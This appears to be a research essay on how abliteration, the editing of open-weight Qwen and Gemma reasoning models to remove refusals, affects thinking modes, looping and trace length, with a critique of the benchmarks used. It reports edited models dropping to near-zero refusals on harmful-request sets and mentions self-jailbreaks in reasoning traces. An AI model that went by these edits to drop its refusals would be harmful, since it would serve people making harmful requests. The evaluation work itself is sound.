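In the model card for *Qwen3-30B-A3B-abliterated*, huihui-ai warns that the typed switch between thinking and non-thinking modes is "not guaranteed to work every time". It gives no failure counts and no comparison with the original model, which leaves unclear whether removing refusals causes the failures.

A more mundane possible cause is the card's example program. It intercepts the typed switch before the model sees it and builds the empty thinking block by hand. This puts one more line break before the block, and one fewer after it, than Qwen's template does. A model trained on one exact layout might behave differently with another. If this layout is the cause, the original model would fail in this program too.

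In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how well the switch works in unedited Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They used gpt-oss-20b to classify the models' responses to three sets of mathematics and science questions. In non-thinking mode, 92% to 100% of responses had an empty thinking block but still contained reasoning in the visible answer.

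The second finding calls for some caution because the researchers reported the judge's verdicts only for Qwen3. An ordinary chat model might have scored about the same, since a worked solution to a mathematics problem counts as reasoning under this scheme and the paper's example prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning.

Their count of words such as "wait" and "hmm" is more informative. On MATH500, a set of competition math problems, Qwen3-8B used these words 83,703 times in thinking mode and 646 times in non-thinking mode. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model with no thinking mode, never used them. Some reasoning habits therefore carry over into non-thinking mode, but by this count at under 1% of the thinking-mode level.

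Leakage can be far worse in other hybrids. Wang and colleagues trained three models from the same Qwen2.5 base: one on thinking examples, one on non-thinking examples and one on both. On MATH500, the hybrid's non-thinking answers averaged 2,971 tokens, compared with 430 for the model trained only on non-thinking examples. In another experiment, they taught reasoning first and mixed in the non-thinking mode afterwards, as Qwen did, which cut the average from 2,214 tokens to 870.

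Since the separation between modes depends this much on training, a later change to the weights could plausibly weaken it. But stray reasoning tags from an edited model aren't evidence of damage by themselves. In *Qwen Fixed Chat Templates*, a replacement template for the later Qwen families, eemin says that unedited Qwen models often produce them too when thinking is off.

### Scores in one mode and the other

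*Sanzaru* (2026) suggests how much performance can differ between the modes. In this benchmark, teams of AI models work on a bomb that changes as they act. Qwen-3.8-Flash played the same 216 episodes with thinking off, with up to 4,096 tokens of thinking, and with no cap, and succeeded in 20.4%, 30.6% and 59.7% of them, respectively. With capped thinking, failures from timeouts fell from 75 to 41 compared with no thinking, but failures from wrong actions rose from 97 to 109.

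With a tight enough token budget, the ranking of the two modes reverses. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) compared them in Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, a school arithmetic test. With 256 tokens for the whole response, the model scored 87.5% without thinking and 18.0% with it. Of the 1,319 thinking responses, 98.6% reached the limit before finishing, and the 18 or so that finished were all correct. An 18.0% score means about 237 correct answers, so most must have come from unfinished responses, in which the scoring program looked for a number. Thinking mode caught up only at 2,048 tokens.

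An edit can also change response length, which can make the edited model look better than the original when the token budget is short. The maker of the edited Qwen3.8-27B tested both models on 200 arithmetic problems. With a 400-token budget, the original scored 68% and the edited model scored 81.5%. Both scored 96.5% with at least 1,024 tokens, so the edited model's advantage apparently came only from its shorter responses.

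First-token KL divergence also depends on the mode, because the first token is the opening `<think>` tag in thinking mode but part of the answer in non-thinking mode.

### Same weights, different defaults

Two people can download the same weights and run them in different modes without either of them changing a setting. Even within Qwen3.5, the 4-billion-parameter model thinks by default while the 2-billion one doesn't. Programs and replacement templates then add defaults of their own:

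- LM Studio's *qwen3.8 27b* starts with thinking on and effort at its highest level, which matches the defaults that Qwen documents.
- eemin's template keeps thinking on but lowers the default effort to the middle level. The stated reason is that the highest level could use up the token budget and return no answer.
- *Revised Qwen Chat Templates* turns thinking off unless the user asks for it.
- BestHub's *How to Turn Thinking Mode On or Off for Qwen3.5 Models* says that llama.cpp, a popular program for running models, leaves thinking off by default. This is second-hand, from a tutorial that the author hadn't checked.

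Some uncensored models come with a changed template. Justbackup's *Qwen3.8-27B-OBLITERATED* is a copy of an abliterated model, and the template for its compressed files inserts an empty thinking block, so the model doesn't think. Someone who compared those files with the original model running Qwen's template would see that the traces were missing and wrongly blame abliteration.

Recording "thinking on" or "thinking off" isn't quite enough either. *S1Arena-MM* (2026), a benchmark for questions about images and video, compared two ways of getting an answer without reasoning: turning thinking off, and using the thinking prompt but closing the trace immediately. The two resulting prompts are identical for the Qwen3.5 models, but the thinking prompt has an extra line about effort for Qwen3.8-27B and an extra flag for the Gemma 4 models. The models whose prompts differed were 2.0 to 6.4 points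 less accurate with the thinking prompt, although they wrote no trace in either case.

In longer conversations, Qwen recommends removing earlier traces for Qwen3.5, while Qwen3.8 keeps them by default. When an edited Qwen3.8 answers a second question, its context may therefore include its own damaged reasoning from the first.

### Two accounts of Qwen3.8-27B

Qwen3.8-27B illustrates these problems together because two makers describe what their edits did in each mode. The one mentioned earlier ran all of AdvBench and HarmBench, two sets of harmful requests, and counted refusals with a keyword search.

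| Requests | Mode | Original refused | Edited model refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (520) | non-thinking | 515 (99%) | 1 (0.2%) |
| AdvBench (520) | thinking | 251 (48%) | 0 |
| HarmBench (393) | non-thinking | 387 (98%) | 45 (11%) |
| HarmBench (393) | thinking | 83 (21%) | 0 |

The other account is the model card that Justbackup hosts, which describes three successive versions of an edit. The second version still refused in thinking mode, and the third refused in neither mode. The card doesn't give refusal counts by mode, and some of its figures are inconsistent. It lists the first version's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, as 81.4% and as 6.0 points below the original model's 84.5%, but the difference is 3.1 points.

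Only the second version conflicts with the first maker's results, most likely because it was edited differently. The edit seems to have been milder, at least in its side effects, since the second version scored 84.3% on MMLU and the third scored 82.3%. According to the card, the second version also still gave safety lectures in place of some answers. An edit that leaves this much caution may let the model rebuild a refusal in its trace, in which case both accounts could be correct about their own models.

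Scoring is another possible reason. The second project scored responses by hand and counted a lecture with no useful content as a failure. A keyword search would miss a lecture that contained none of its phrases, and the phrase list that Yang and colleagues checked caught only 36% of refusals. If the first maker's search missed about half of the original model's refusals in thinking mode, the true AdvBench refusal rate would be close to 100% in both modes, and the apparent drop to 48% would come from the scoring. Missed refusals matter less for the edited model. The search found no refusals in 520 responses, so even if it caught only 36% of them, a true refusal rate above about 1.6% would be unlikely, provided that the edited model words its refusals in the usual way.

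The token budget could produce the same drop. The maker gives a token limit for the arithmetic test but not for the refusal tests, and Qwen3.8's traces can be very long. Qwen recommends allowing up to 262,144 tokens for reasoning. Suppose the original model would have refused every AdvBench request but reached an answer only 251 times before hitting the limit. If the unfinished traces contained none of the listed phrases, the search would count 251 refusals, the number in the table. Similarly, an edited model that never reached an answer could score zero refusals.

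The search may have covered different kinds of text in the two modes, though the evidence is slight. The maker checked the 45 HarmBench responses that the search had flagged in the edited model's non-thinking mode and judged them to be mostly false alarms on copyright requests. Some were song lyrics or passages of fiction that happened to contain a phrase like "I can't". The same requests produced no false alarms in thinking mode, which is odd if the model wrote similar lyrics and passages there. Perhaps the search covered only the beginning of each response, which in thinking mode is the trace, or perhaps many responses ended before the answer. The model may also have handled those requests differently after thinking about them.

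The interpretation of the edited model's result also depends on whether the search covered the trace. If it did, a loose search found no refusal phrases in the reasoning about 913 harmful requests, which would be decent evidence against a mismatch between trace and answer in this model. If it covered only the answers, every trace could have contained arguments for refusal.

The original model's lower refusal rate in thinking mode could also be real. The self-jailbreaks that Mao and colleagues described take place in the trace, which non-thinking mode leaves empty. The counts alone can't distinguish a real drop from refusals whose phrasing the search missed or traces that never finished. It would help greatly to know how many of the 269 AdvBench responses the search didn't flag never reached an answer, how many refused in other words, and how many complied.

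### What a report on a hybrid model should state

A usable report gives results for both the original and the edited model in both modes. Without the original's thinking-mode results, the first maker's readers would compare the edited model's zero with a 99% refusal rate instead of the comparable 48%. The original's faults also belong in the report, since unedited 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models sometimes never closed the trace, according to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026).

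For each set, the report should print the exact text the model received after the template was applied, because the mode's name doesn't indicate whether that text included an extra line about effort or a hand-built thinking block. It should also give the token budget and the number of responses that reached it before an answer appeared. For refusal tests, it should state whether the scorer read the trace, the answer or both.

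## Thinking that loops and never reaches an answer

A response is unfinished if it reaches the token budget before any answer appears. The unfinished rate is the share of such responses in a test. Testers sometimes call this the looping rate, but a trace can run out of tokens in three ways, and only two of them are thinking loops.

The robe problem can illustrate both kinds of loop. A model that writes "so the total is three" until the token budget runs out is repeating itself word for word. It is circling if it gets three, checks whether "that much" refers to the blue fibre, gets three again and then repeats the check in new words. A model can also run out of tokens while making slow progress. If a harder problem has forty cases to check and the budget ends at the thirtieth, the model might have finished with more tokens.

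Circling can turn into word-for-word repetition. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) describes an unedited 1.5-billion-parameter model working on a competition problem about splitting the letters A to L into six two-letter words. The model counted the possible pairings correctly, but then kept re-deriving the fact that each word is a pair in alphabetical order, and eventually printed one statement of that fact over and over.

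In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) found the same order of events in other unedited models. They grouped the sentences of each trace by the model's internal state at each sentence, which roughly groups them by meaning. The trace began cycling among the same groups before any sentence repeated exactly. A simple classifier trained on these internal states flagged coming loops about 35 to 50 sentences ahead on average. Depending on the model, it caught 64% to 76% of the loops, with false alarms on 24% to 34% of the traces that never looped.

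The number of loops a tester finds therefore depends on the definition. Pipis and colleagues count a response as looping if the same run of 30 words or word pieces appears at least 20 times. This catches the endless statement but would miss much repetition of the same ideas in different words. The unfinished rate includes any loop that uses up the budget, but it also includes slow progress. In *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models*, Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-32B budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 32,000 tokens on a set of hard science questions. The unmodified model was more accurate with the largest budget than with the smallest, so some of the traces cut off by the smallest budget had been making progress.

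They also split loops by whether the trace already contained an answer. In a path-finding failure, the repetition starts before any answer appears. In a commitment failure, the model has written an answer but keeps checking or restating it, so a program could still recover the answer from the trace.

### Ten edited versions of Gemma 4 12B

The best evidence that abliteration can raise the unfinished rate comes from Abliterlitics, which tested the original Gemma 4 12B and ten edited models on the same 1,319 GSM8K problems with thinking on. The two fine-tuned versions in the comparison finished about as often as the original. The headline score is accuracy over all the problems, with unfinished ones counted as wrong. The answered-only score is accuracy over the problems the model answered.

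| Maker | Unfinished | Headline score | Answered-only score | Blocks of weights edited (of 666) | First-token KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (original) | 100 (7.6%) | 82.0% | 88.7% | – | – |
| coder3101 | 91 (6.9%) | 83.4% | 89.6% | 86 | 0.282 |
| wangzhang (abliterix) | 101 (7.7%) | 81.0% | 87.8% | 58 | 0.090 |
| prithivMLmods | 105 (8.0%) | 81.3% | 88.3% | 56 | 0.064 |
| llmfan46 | 110 (8.3%) | 83.0% | 90.6% | 16 | 0.181 |
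| heterodoxin | 110 (8.3%) | 80.6% | 87.9% | 60 | 0.193 |
| TrevorJS | 114 (8.6%) | 81.3% | 89.0% | 66 | 0.087 |
| jwest33 | 259 (19.6%) | 71.4% | 88.9% | 329 | 0.242 |
| OBLITERATUS | 280 (21.2%) | 68.1% | 86.4% | 144 | 0.532 |
| huihui-ai | 317 (24.0%) | 66.9% | 88.0% | 12 | 0.843 |
| OpenYourMind | 504 (38.2%) | 53.1% | 86.0% | 620 | 2.279 |

For six of the edited models, the share of problems left unfinished was within about one percentage point of the original's, a difference chance could produce with this many problems. The other four left 2.6 to 5 times as many problems unfinished as the original did, which chance can't explain. So abliteration disrupted the trace in four of these ten models, but it doesn't have to. Abliterlitics picked the models for popularity and recency, and all of them come from one original, so four in ten isn't an estimate for edited models in general.

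Abliterlitics calls the unfinished responses "thinking loops" without distinguishing between repetition, circling and slow progress, and it doesn't give the token budget for GSM8K. Most of these responses probably are loops, since school arithmetic rarely needs a very long trace.

A faulty test can also produce empty responses. In the first GSM8K run, 92% of responses were empty because worked examples in the prompt set off loops in which the model kept reformatting its text, and a rule that ended the output at the word "Question:" cut traces off. Abliterlitics removed both and reran the original model. If it had run only an edited model on the faulty set-up, the result would have looked like catastrophic damage from the edit.

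### How many correct answers the loops cost

The headline score of huihui-ai's model was 15.1 points below the original's, but its answered-only score was only 0.7 points lower. In whole problems, the original got 1,081 right and the edited model 882, a loss of 199. The edited model also left 217 more problems unfinished. If those were ordinary problems, the original's answered-only accuracy suggests how many correct answers they cost:

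217 × 0.887 ≈ 192

The remaining 7 or so of the 199 come from slightly worse answers on the problems the model did finish. Abliterlitics concludes that the edit left the model's mathematical ability intact and that loops account for the whole gap.

But unfinished problems aren't a random sample. Pipis and colleagues ranked competition problems by difficulty and found that, when their 1.5-billion-parameter model always chose the most likely token, it looped on 51% of the hard ones and 13% of the easy ones. If huihui-ai's model also got stuck mostly on harder problems, the ones it finished were easier than average, and its score on the problems it answered should have gone up. In that case, a level score would mean the model had lost ability.

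We can see how large that loss could be by assuming that the 100 problems the original model left unfinished are among the 317 the edited model left unfinished. Both models then answered the same 1,002 problems, and the split depends on how many of the 217 problems that only the original finished it got right.

| Right answers by the original among the extra 217 | Original's score on the shared 1,002 | Edited model's score on the same 1,002 | Correct answers lost to unfinished traces | Lost to worse answers |
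|---|---|---|---|---|
| 192 | 88.7% | 88.0% | 192 | 7 |
| 130 | 94.9% | 88.0% | 130 | 69 |
| 79 | 100% | 88.0% | 79 | 120 |

In the last case, the edited model got stuck on every problem that the original answered wrongly. This extreme is consistent with the totals but implausible. A result between the first two cases seems more likely, and unfinished traces would still account for most of the loss in that range. Settling the question would require comparing the two models' results problem by problem.

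The same doubt applies even more to OpenYourMind's model, which answered only 815 problems. If those were mostly the easy ones, its score of 86.0% on answered problems overstates its ability. The model also lost 22.4 points on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test that Abliterlitics scored without letting the models write a trace, so loops can't explain all of the damage.

### Do edit size and KL divergence predict looping?

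Bigger edits did not consistently cause more loops. The three models with the most edited blocks of weights all had high unfinished rates, but huihui-ai edited only 12 weight matrices, the fewest of anyone, and its model had the second-highest rate. The average size of the change within the edited blocks was no better a predictor. It was largest in llmfan46's model, which left 8.3% unfinished, and smallest in the models from OpenYourMind and jwest33.

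KL divergence predicts the unfinished rate somewhat better than the number of edited blocks does. All three models with a KL above 0.5 had high unfinished rates, and all five below 0.2 had normal ones. The two in between, jwest33's and coder3101's, had nearly the same KL but different unfinished rates. A few odd prompts don't explain this, because their median KL over the 100 test prompts was also nearly the same, at about 0.05. Over the ten models, the rank correlation with the unfinished rate is about 0.64 for KL and 0.31 for the number of edited blocks, where 1 would be a perfect match. With only ten models, even 0.64 is borderline evidence.

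It's a little surprising that these KL figures predict anything about loops, since they cover only the first token of a response. The change needed at each token is also tiny, far smaller than the one in the robe example. Suppose that a trace takes 1,000 tokens, that each token has the same small chance of starting a loop, and that no loop ever ends. That chance has to be about 1 in 12,700 to leave 7.6% of traces unfinished, and about 1 in 3,600 to leave 24.0% unfinished.

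### Counting a response with no answer as compliance

Abliterlitics also gave the models 400 harmful requests and had another language model judge whether each response complied. The judge read the whole trace together with the answer. For huihui-ai's model, 80 responses had no answer, but the judge recorded only 41 refusals, so it must have counted at least 39 unanswered responses as compliance. The same subtraction gives a minimum of 10 for coder3101's model, 9 for jwest33's and 7 for TrevorJS's.

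This can happen when the model drafts the requested material in its trace but never reaches the answer. Counting the draft is defensible as a measure of risk, because anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its trace. It's misleading as a measure of whether the model works, because someone who reads only the answer gets nothing. The judge is also instructed to count a loop that never produces real content as a refusal. The same fault can therefore raise or lower a model's compliance figure, depending on what the trace contained before the model got stuck.

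Harmful requests are a poor test for loops because a refusal takes few tokens and compliance can take many. A model that stops refusing will probably reach the token budget more often even if its reasoning is sound. The original model reached no answer on 58 of the 400 requests (14.5%). coder3101's model reached none on 86 (21.5%), though it finished more of the arithmetic problems than the original.

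### The 44.8% figure for a Qwen model

An edited Qwen model with 27 billion parameters reportedly had a higher rate, with 44.8% of its responses stalling in thinking loops. The figure appears in *Abliterlitics Benchmarks 8 Uncensored Qwen 27B Variants Across 167 GPU Hours*, an unsigned Daily News summary of another Abliterlitics comparison. The summary doesn't specify the Qwen version, the task on which the 44.8% was measured, or how often the original model looped.

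The version is probably Qwen3.8-27B, because one of the eight models in the summary comes from OrcaRouter, whose *Qwen3.8 27B Uncensored* is an edit of that model. The task is harder to guess. If Abliterlitics used the same tests as for Gemma, 44.8% could be 591 of the 1,319 arithmetic problems or 179 of the 400 harmful requests.

Without the original model's rate, the figure doesn't show that editing caused damage, since unedited Qwen3.8 might have left many of the same responses unfinished. The summary attributes the looping to aggressive editing, which changed 841 of the looping model's 850 blocks of weights, and concludes that small edits preserve reasoning much better. OpenYourMind's Gemma model fits that explanation, but huihui-ai's model, with 12 blocks edited, doesn't.

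### Small errors over a long trace

Researchers have studied the causes of looping almost entirely in unedited models. Pipis and colleagues observed that distilled models loop far more than the models they learned from. With greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most likely next token, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses to competition problems, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in 4%. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would loop no more than the teacher, so the extra loops must come from errors in what it learned.

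They describe two ways in which such errors could cause loops. The first needs a point in the trace where the useful next step is hard to pick out but an easy step backwards is available, such as restating a known fact. Suppose the teacher takes the useful step with probability 0.7 and the backward step with probability 0.3. A student that can't tell the useful step from four other candidates will spread the 0.7 evenly over all five:

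0.7 / 5 = 0.14

The backward step still has a probability of 0.3, so it is now the most likely single choice. Under greedy decoding, the student takes it, returns to the same point and takes it again. With only two candidates, each would get 0.35, and the student would move forward at least half the time, depending on which one it chose.

To check this, the researchers trained small models to navigate a simple graph with five paths, where they could always reset to the start. The models kept moving back and forth between the start and the junction. With greedy decoding, they reached the goal in only 5.5% of cases, compared with 20% for picking a path at random.

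The second mechanism can cause loops even when no step is hard. When several steps were about equally good, the trained model was still slightly more likely to choose some of them. On consecutive visits to the same junction, its first choice was the same 80% of the time, so it kept going down the same dead ends. One of the real traces looks similar. The model made a mistake in a divisibility problem, reached a contradiction, started again and repeated the mistake several times.

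Once a loop starts, it tends to strengthen itself. Duan and colleagues measured a model's uncertainty about the next token and found that it fell towards zero when repetition began. The model attended more and more to its most recent text, which by then was the repeated passage. Just before the repetition began, words such as "But" and "Wait" appeared unusually often, typically because the model was stuck and kept retrying.

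The two groups disagree about whether larger models loop less. Pipis and colleagues found that they do, but Duan and colleagues found no significant relation between size and looping on LoopBench, their set of 700 problems designed to provoke loops, such as long division to many digits and the Tower of Hanoi. Duan and colleagues count repeated sentences and repeated digits separately, and their numbers may explain the disagreement. Going from Qwen3-8B to the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions, sentence loops fell from 10.4% to 5.4% and 4.3%, while digit loops rose from 18.9% to 22.0% and 26.4%, so the total hardly changed. Reasoning models' loops on ordinary problems are mostly repeated sentences, so larger models may well loop less on those problems.

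Abliteration could set off either mechanism. If the edit weakens the signal that marks the useful next step, that step becomes less probable, and an easy backward step can become more likely than it. Because the edit is the same at every token, its errors may also push the model in the same direction each time it returns to a similar point, rather than cancelling out. This is a hypothesis, since neither group tested edited models. An experiment by Pipis and colleagues could easily be adapted to test it. They took a student model's trace from just before the final loop and had the teacher model continue it, and the teacher made progress. The same swap between an edited model and its original would show whether the edit changes what happens where the loop begins.

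### Greedy decoding and compressed weights

All the reasoning models that Pipis and colleagues tested looped under greedy decoding, at rates of up to 76% for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1 and 37% for the 32-billion-parameter one. Choosing tokens more randomly largely eliminated the looping, but the smaller models still wrote longer traces than the larger ones. In the graph task, randomness stopped the loops that came from slight preferences, raising accuracy from 44% to about 99%. It helped less when the useful step was hard to identify. In a version of that task where the model had also learned to explore other paths, its routes were still 2.7 times as long as a perfect learner's.

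Greedy decoding alone can't explain the Gemma results. Abliterlitics doesn't say how the models chose tokens on GSM8K, but it evaluated them all identically, so the difference between an edited model and the original must come from the edit. The decoding method could still make that difference larger. If an edit moves "Wait" from slightly less likely than the closing tag to slightly more likely, a model that samples at random will behave almost as before, while a greedy one will keep thinking every time. Comparing edited and original models under both methods would test this.

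Compression is the closest parallel to abliteration, because it also changes a finished model's weights without retraining on new examples. Alimaskina and colleagues stored each weight of Qwen3 models in 2 bits instead of 16, which produced longer traces, more loops and more traces that never closed. Across model-benchmark pairs, those with larger increases in looping tended to lose more accuracy (a correlation of −0.85). On the hard science questions, the compressed 32-billion-parameter model scored about the same with 32,000 tokens as with 4,000, although its traces grew much longer. This suggests looping, since a model making slow progress should answer more questions correctly when given more tokens.

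The researchers then added a program that detected loops and either took an answer already in the trace or passed the problem to the uncompressed model. This raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 17.2% to 74.2%. Some of that gain came from the uncompressed model, so it doesn't show how many of the looping traces already contained a correct answer. But the researchers found that the compressed models often derived the correct answer and then failed to stop. It would be useful to know whether OpenYourMind's Gemma model did the same on the 504 problems it left unfinished.

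Abliterlitics ran the models at full precision, so compression didn't cause those failures. But someone who sees a heavily compressed copy of an edited model loop can't tell whether the edit or the compression is responsible without also running a compressed copy of the original.

The chat template may also cause loops. The model card for *Qwen3.8 27B Uncensored Heretic T10 BF16* describes a loop in an edited model that stopped when its makers switched the reasoning effort from the highest level to the lowest. At the highest level, Qwen's template adds an instruction to check assumptions and consider alternatives, which is roughly what a looping trace already does repeatedly. The card presents this as troubleshooting, gives no rates, and doesn't show whether the original model looped under the same instruction.

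### A weakened signal to stop

Of the candidate causes, a weakened signal to stop has been tested most directly on edited models. In *Qwen3.8 27B Abliterated SFT*, jenerallee78 gave several models complete answers and measured the probability each gave to the token that ends a response. At the natural end of an answer, the original Qwen3.8-27B and four edited versions all gave that token a probability of 0.86 to 0.96. The edited models could still recognise an ending in text they hadn't written.

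The edited models did worse when they had to write the text themselves. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, only 19% to 43% of five edited models' compliant answers to harmful requests ended on their own, compared with 64% of the original's. On harmless prompts, the edited models stopped about as often as the original (36% to 39%, against 33%). jenerallee78 concludes that the edits leave the stop signal in place but lead the model to produce text that doesn't reach a natural ending.

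That may be right, but the comparison is shaky. The original complied so rarely that its 64% comes from only 14 answers, and the 95% interval, roughly 39% to 84%, includes the best of the edited models. Answers that needed more than 1,024 tokens also count as failures to stop, and jenerallee78 was comparing rival models with one of their own. msuiche's *Autoresearch* describes a similar problem in an edited model from another family, which kept listing items until it hit the token limit, but doesn't report how often this happened.

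On harmful requests, the model might also fail to stop because it never decides whether to comply. dealignai's *Abliteration at the Hybrid Frontier* describes increasingly strong interventions on a 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. The model first refused, then alternated between the opening of a compliant answer and a refusal, and finally repeated a single phrase. The paper describes this output text but gives no rates. Indecision about complying also can't explain loops on arithmetic problems, which give the model nothing to refuse.

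Neither account fits the Gemma models well. jenerallee78 ran the test with thinking off, so it concerns the token that ends a whole response, and the damage appeared only on harmful requests. The four Gemma models with high unfinished rates failed on school arithmetic, before writing an answer. Even on the harmful requests, 820 responses from the ten edited Gemma models reached the token limit and 790 had no answer, so nearly all the responses that reached the limit were still inside the trace. The relevant signal is the tag that closes the trace, which jenerallee78's test didn't cover.

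A test of that tag would also have to check what the model writes afterwards. *‹/think› Doesn’t Stop Reasoning* (Koh, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes inserting the closing tag partway through unedited models' traces to make them answer early. The models sometimes kept reasoning in the space meant for the answer. A model can therefore close its trace and still be stuck in a loop, and a tester who counts only empty answers would record that response as finished.

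## Thinking that is skipped, shortened or switches language

Besides loops, which make a trace too long, people who run uncensored models complain of traces that are missing, cut short, or written partly in the wrong language. Showing that the edit caused any of these problems requires a different kind of evidence.

| Fault | What happens | Evidence needed to blame the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped thinking | The model writes no reasoning before its answer | Raw output with empty traces more often than the original's, under the same template |
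| Shortened thinking | The trace is shorter than the original's on the same prompt | Trace lengths on prompts that both models answered |
| Language fault | The trace or answer changes language or turns to gibberish | Rates for both models on the same prompts, with the same compression |

The evidence is mostly anecdotal and comes from comments under model pages, warnings in model cards and a few quoted sentences. Only trace length has been measured in edited models, and the measurements are easy to misread.

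### Edited R1 models that answer without thinking

Complaints about skipped thinking mostly concern the smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which huihui-ai abliterated in early 2025. On the card for *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B-abliterated*, huihui-ai warns that the opening think tag may not appear, or that the model may refuse, and suggests giving the model an example first. The card for *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B-abliterated-v2* has the same warning, but the card for *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B-abliterated-v2* doesn't. The warning doesn't include how often either problem occurs.

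Users also report skipped thinking. In the thread *bad performance*, gigascake complained that the edited 32-billion-parameter model gave broken answers. Another user asked that model in Chinese how to reach Google from mainland China and got an answer with no thinking. The original model also skipped thinking when the same user asked it the question in English. In discussion of huihui-ai's *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B-abliterated*, users report that both versions of the edited 14-billion-parameter model go straight to an official-sounding statement or a refusal when asked about subjects such as Taiwan. One found that the edited 32B model skipped thinking on simply worded questions but started a trace about half the time on more complex ones.

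Reasoning models sometimes skip their traces even before their refusals are removed. *Steering the CensorShip* (Cyberey and Evans, 2025) measured how often three unedited R1 distillations did this. Its sensitive prompts were ones that researchers expected the Chinese Communist Party to object to.

| Original model | Harmful prompts (513) | Harmless prompts (500) | Sensitive prompts (1,455) |
|---|---|---|---|
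| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 2.0% | 3.0% | 59.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% | 2.4% | 75.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 2.9% | 1.6% | 74.8% |

The original 32B model skips its trace on about three in four political questions, so a few skipped traces from the edited model are almost no evidence about the edit. The official statements could also reflect the original model's behavior. Depending on the model, 33% to 44% of the originals' responses to sensitive prompts had no trace and no refusal phrase, and those answers often followed the Chinese government's position.

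An edit aimed at refusal would probably not change the model's habit of skipping its reasoning trace. The original 32B model rarely skipped its trace on either harmful or harmless requests, so the refusal direction should contain little information about skipping. Cyberey and Evans found a separate direction for skipping in the 7B model's activations.

*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) describes the same behavior in the original 70-billion-parameter distillation. When the researchers forced that model to skip its trace, it refused only 3 of 100 queries, so an empty trace rarely caused a refusal by itself.

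An edit could still make skipping more common. Nobody seems to have published skip rates for an edited R1 model, so we can't tell from the user reports whether it does.

### Missing tags and missing traces

DeepSeek's template, like the one for Qwen's Thinking-2507 models, supplies the opening tag, so the output can contain a trace without that tag. In *Chat template foot gun with DeepSeek distilled models and RL format reward*, lewtun asked an original 1.5-billion-parameter R1 distillation what 1 + 1 is. The output contained several sentences of reasoning, a closing tag and the answer, but no opening tag. lewtun's team rewarded models in training for putting their reasoning between two tags, and the R1 distillations could hardly ever earn that reward.

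Other programs make the same mistake. In *Adding ‹think›\n after chat template will cause vllm to not return reasoning_content*, kebeliu reports that vLLM, a program for serving models, returned an empty reasoning field for the original R1 once the chat template supplied the ‹think› tag. SambaNova's *Behavior of ‹think› Tag in QwQ-32B Model Responses* describes a closing tag with no opening tag as expected behaviour in QwQ-32B, another unedited model.

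| Template supplies | Model writes | Did it think? |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | opening tag, trace, closing tag, answer | yes |
| opening tag | trace, closing tag, answer | yes |
| nothing | reasoning without tags, then answer | yes |
| opening tag | blank lines, closing tag, answer | no |
| nothing | answer only | no |

A tester who searches for the opening tag can be sure of getting only the first and last rows right. A template that omits the tag can also make a model actually skip its thinking. According to lewtun, a distilled model that isn't given the tag will typically revert to the format of the ordinary chat model it was built from. An edited copy packaged with such a template could therefore stop thinking even if the edit did no harm.

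In *Update README.md*, msr2000 added a warning to DeepSeek's model card that R1-series models "tend to bypass thinking pattern" on certain queries, which can hurt performance. The note recommends starting every output with the opening thinking tag and a line break. DeepSeek's *Update README.md* (2025) added the note to a distilled model's card on 1 February 2025.

In these models, a single line break is one token and a double line break is another. After the opening tag, a single break leads into a normal trace, while a double break leads straight to the closing tag. Cyberey and Evans supplied the tag without a line break, so the model could still skip its reasoning. DeepSeek's recommended text includes the single break, so the trace starts normally. Two testers could therefore get very different skip rates from the same weights if only one of them supplied the line break.

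The advice does not apply to newer models. NVIDIA's *deepseek r1 0528*, which reproduces DeepSeek's model card for the May 2025 update, lists the forced tag as no longer required.

huihui-ai's warning that the tag "does not appear" fits several rows of the table. The raw output and the exact template would show which one the maker saw, but the cards provide neither.

### Trace length depends on how often the model refuses

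Abliterlitics' *Gemma 4 E4B* compares 23 variants of a smaller sibling of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. It finds that many of them beat the original at school arithmetic, and makes the general claim that "abliteration shortens thinking chains". But on its 400 harmful requests, the original's traces were the shortest, averaging 1,157 characters. The 19 variants that involved abliteration each averaged between 1,709 and 2,401.

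Refusals explain much of this gap. The original model refused 277 of the 400 requests, and a refusal needs little reasoning because there is no answer to plan.

Suppose the original spends 700 characters on a trace that ends in refusal. To average 1,157 overall, it must spend about 2,186 on each of the 123 requests it answers:

(277 × 700 + 123 × 2,186) / 400 ≈ 1,157

Now suppose an edit makes the model answer everything and also shortens each of those longer traces by 10%. The new average is about 1,967 characters, 70% above the original model's. The average rises even though every trace that leads to an answer is shorter.

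The variants that kept refusing support this explanation. Three models that refused between 262 and 277 requests wrote traces averaging only 1,276 to 1,324 characters. The exception is a model fine-tuned on reasoning examples from Claude, which refused 240 requests but averaged 2,069 characters. Its training probably taught it to write longer traces whether or not it refuses.

A fair comparison would use only requests that both models answered. This test has at most 123 of those, and 100 of them ask for copyrighted text, so the comparison would mostly measure how long a model thinks before reciting lyrics or a passage from a book. Harmless questions would allow a better comparison.

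The arithmetic test uses harmless questions, but its figures don't support the claim either. The original model's responses averaged 331 characters. Twelve variants averaged fewer and eleven averaged more, and several of the differences were tiny. Two variants with identical weights averaged 343 and 347 characters, so a gap of a few characters isn't evidence that two variants differ.

In the same table, 16 variants score higher than the original, eight with shorter responses and eight with longer ones. The highest-scoring variant's responses averaged 419 characters. The three variants with much shorter responses, at 237 to 288 characters, lost more than 20 points. One could just as well conclude that short responses are a symptom of damage.

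Abliterlitics doesn't specify whether these figures include the trace. They may not, since 331 characters is barely enough for a worked solution. If the program counted only the visible answer, the arithmetic test provides no information about trace length.

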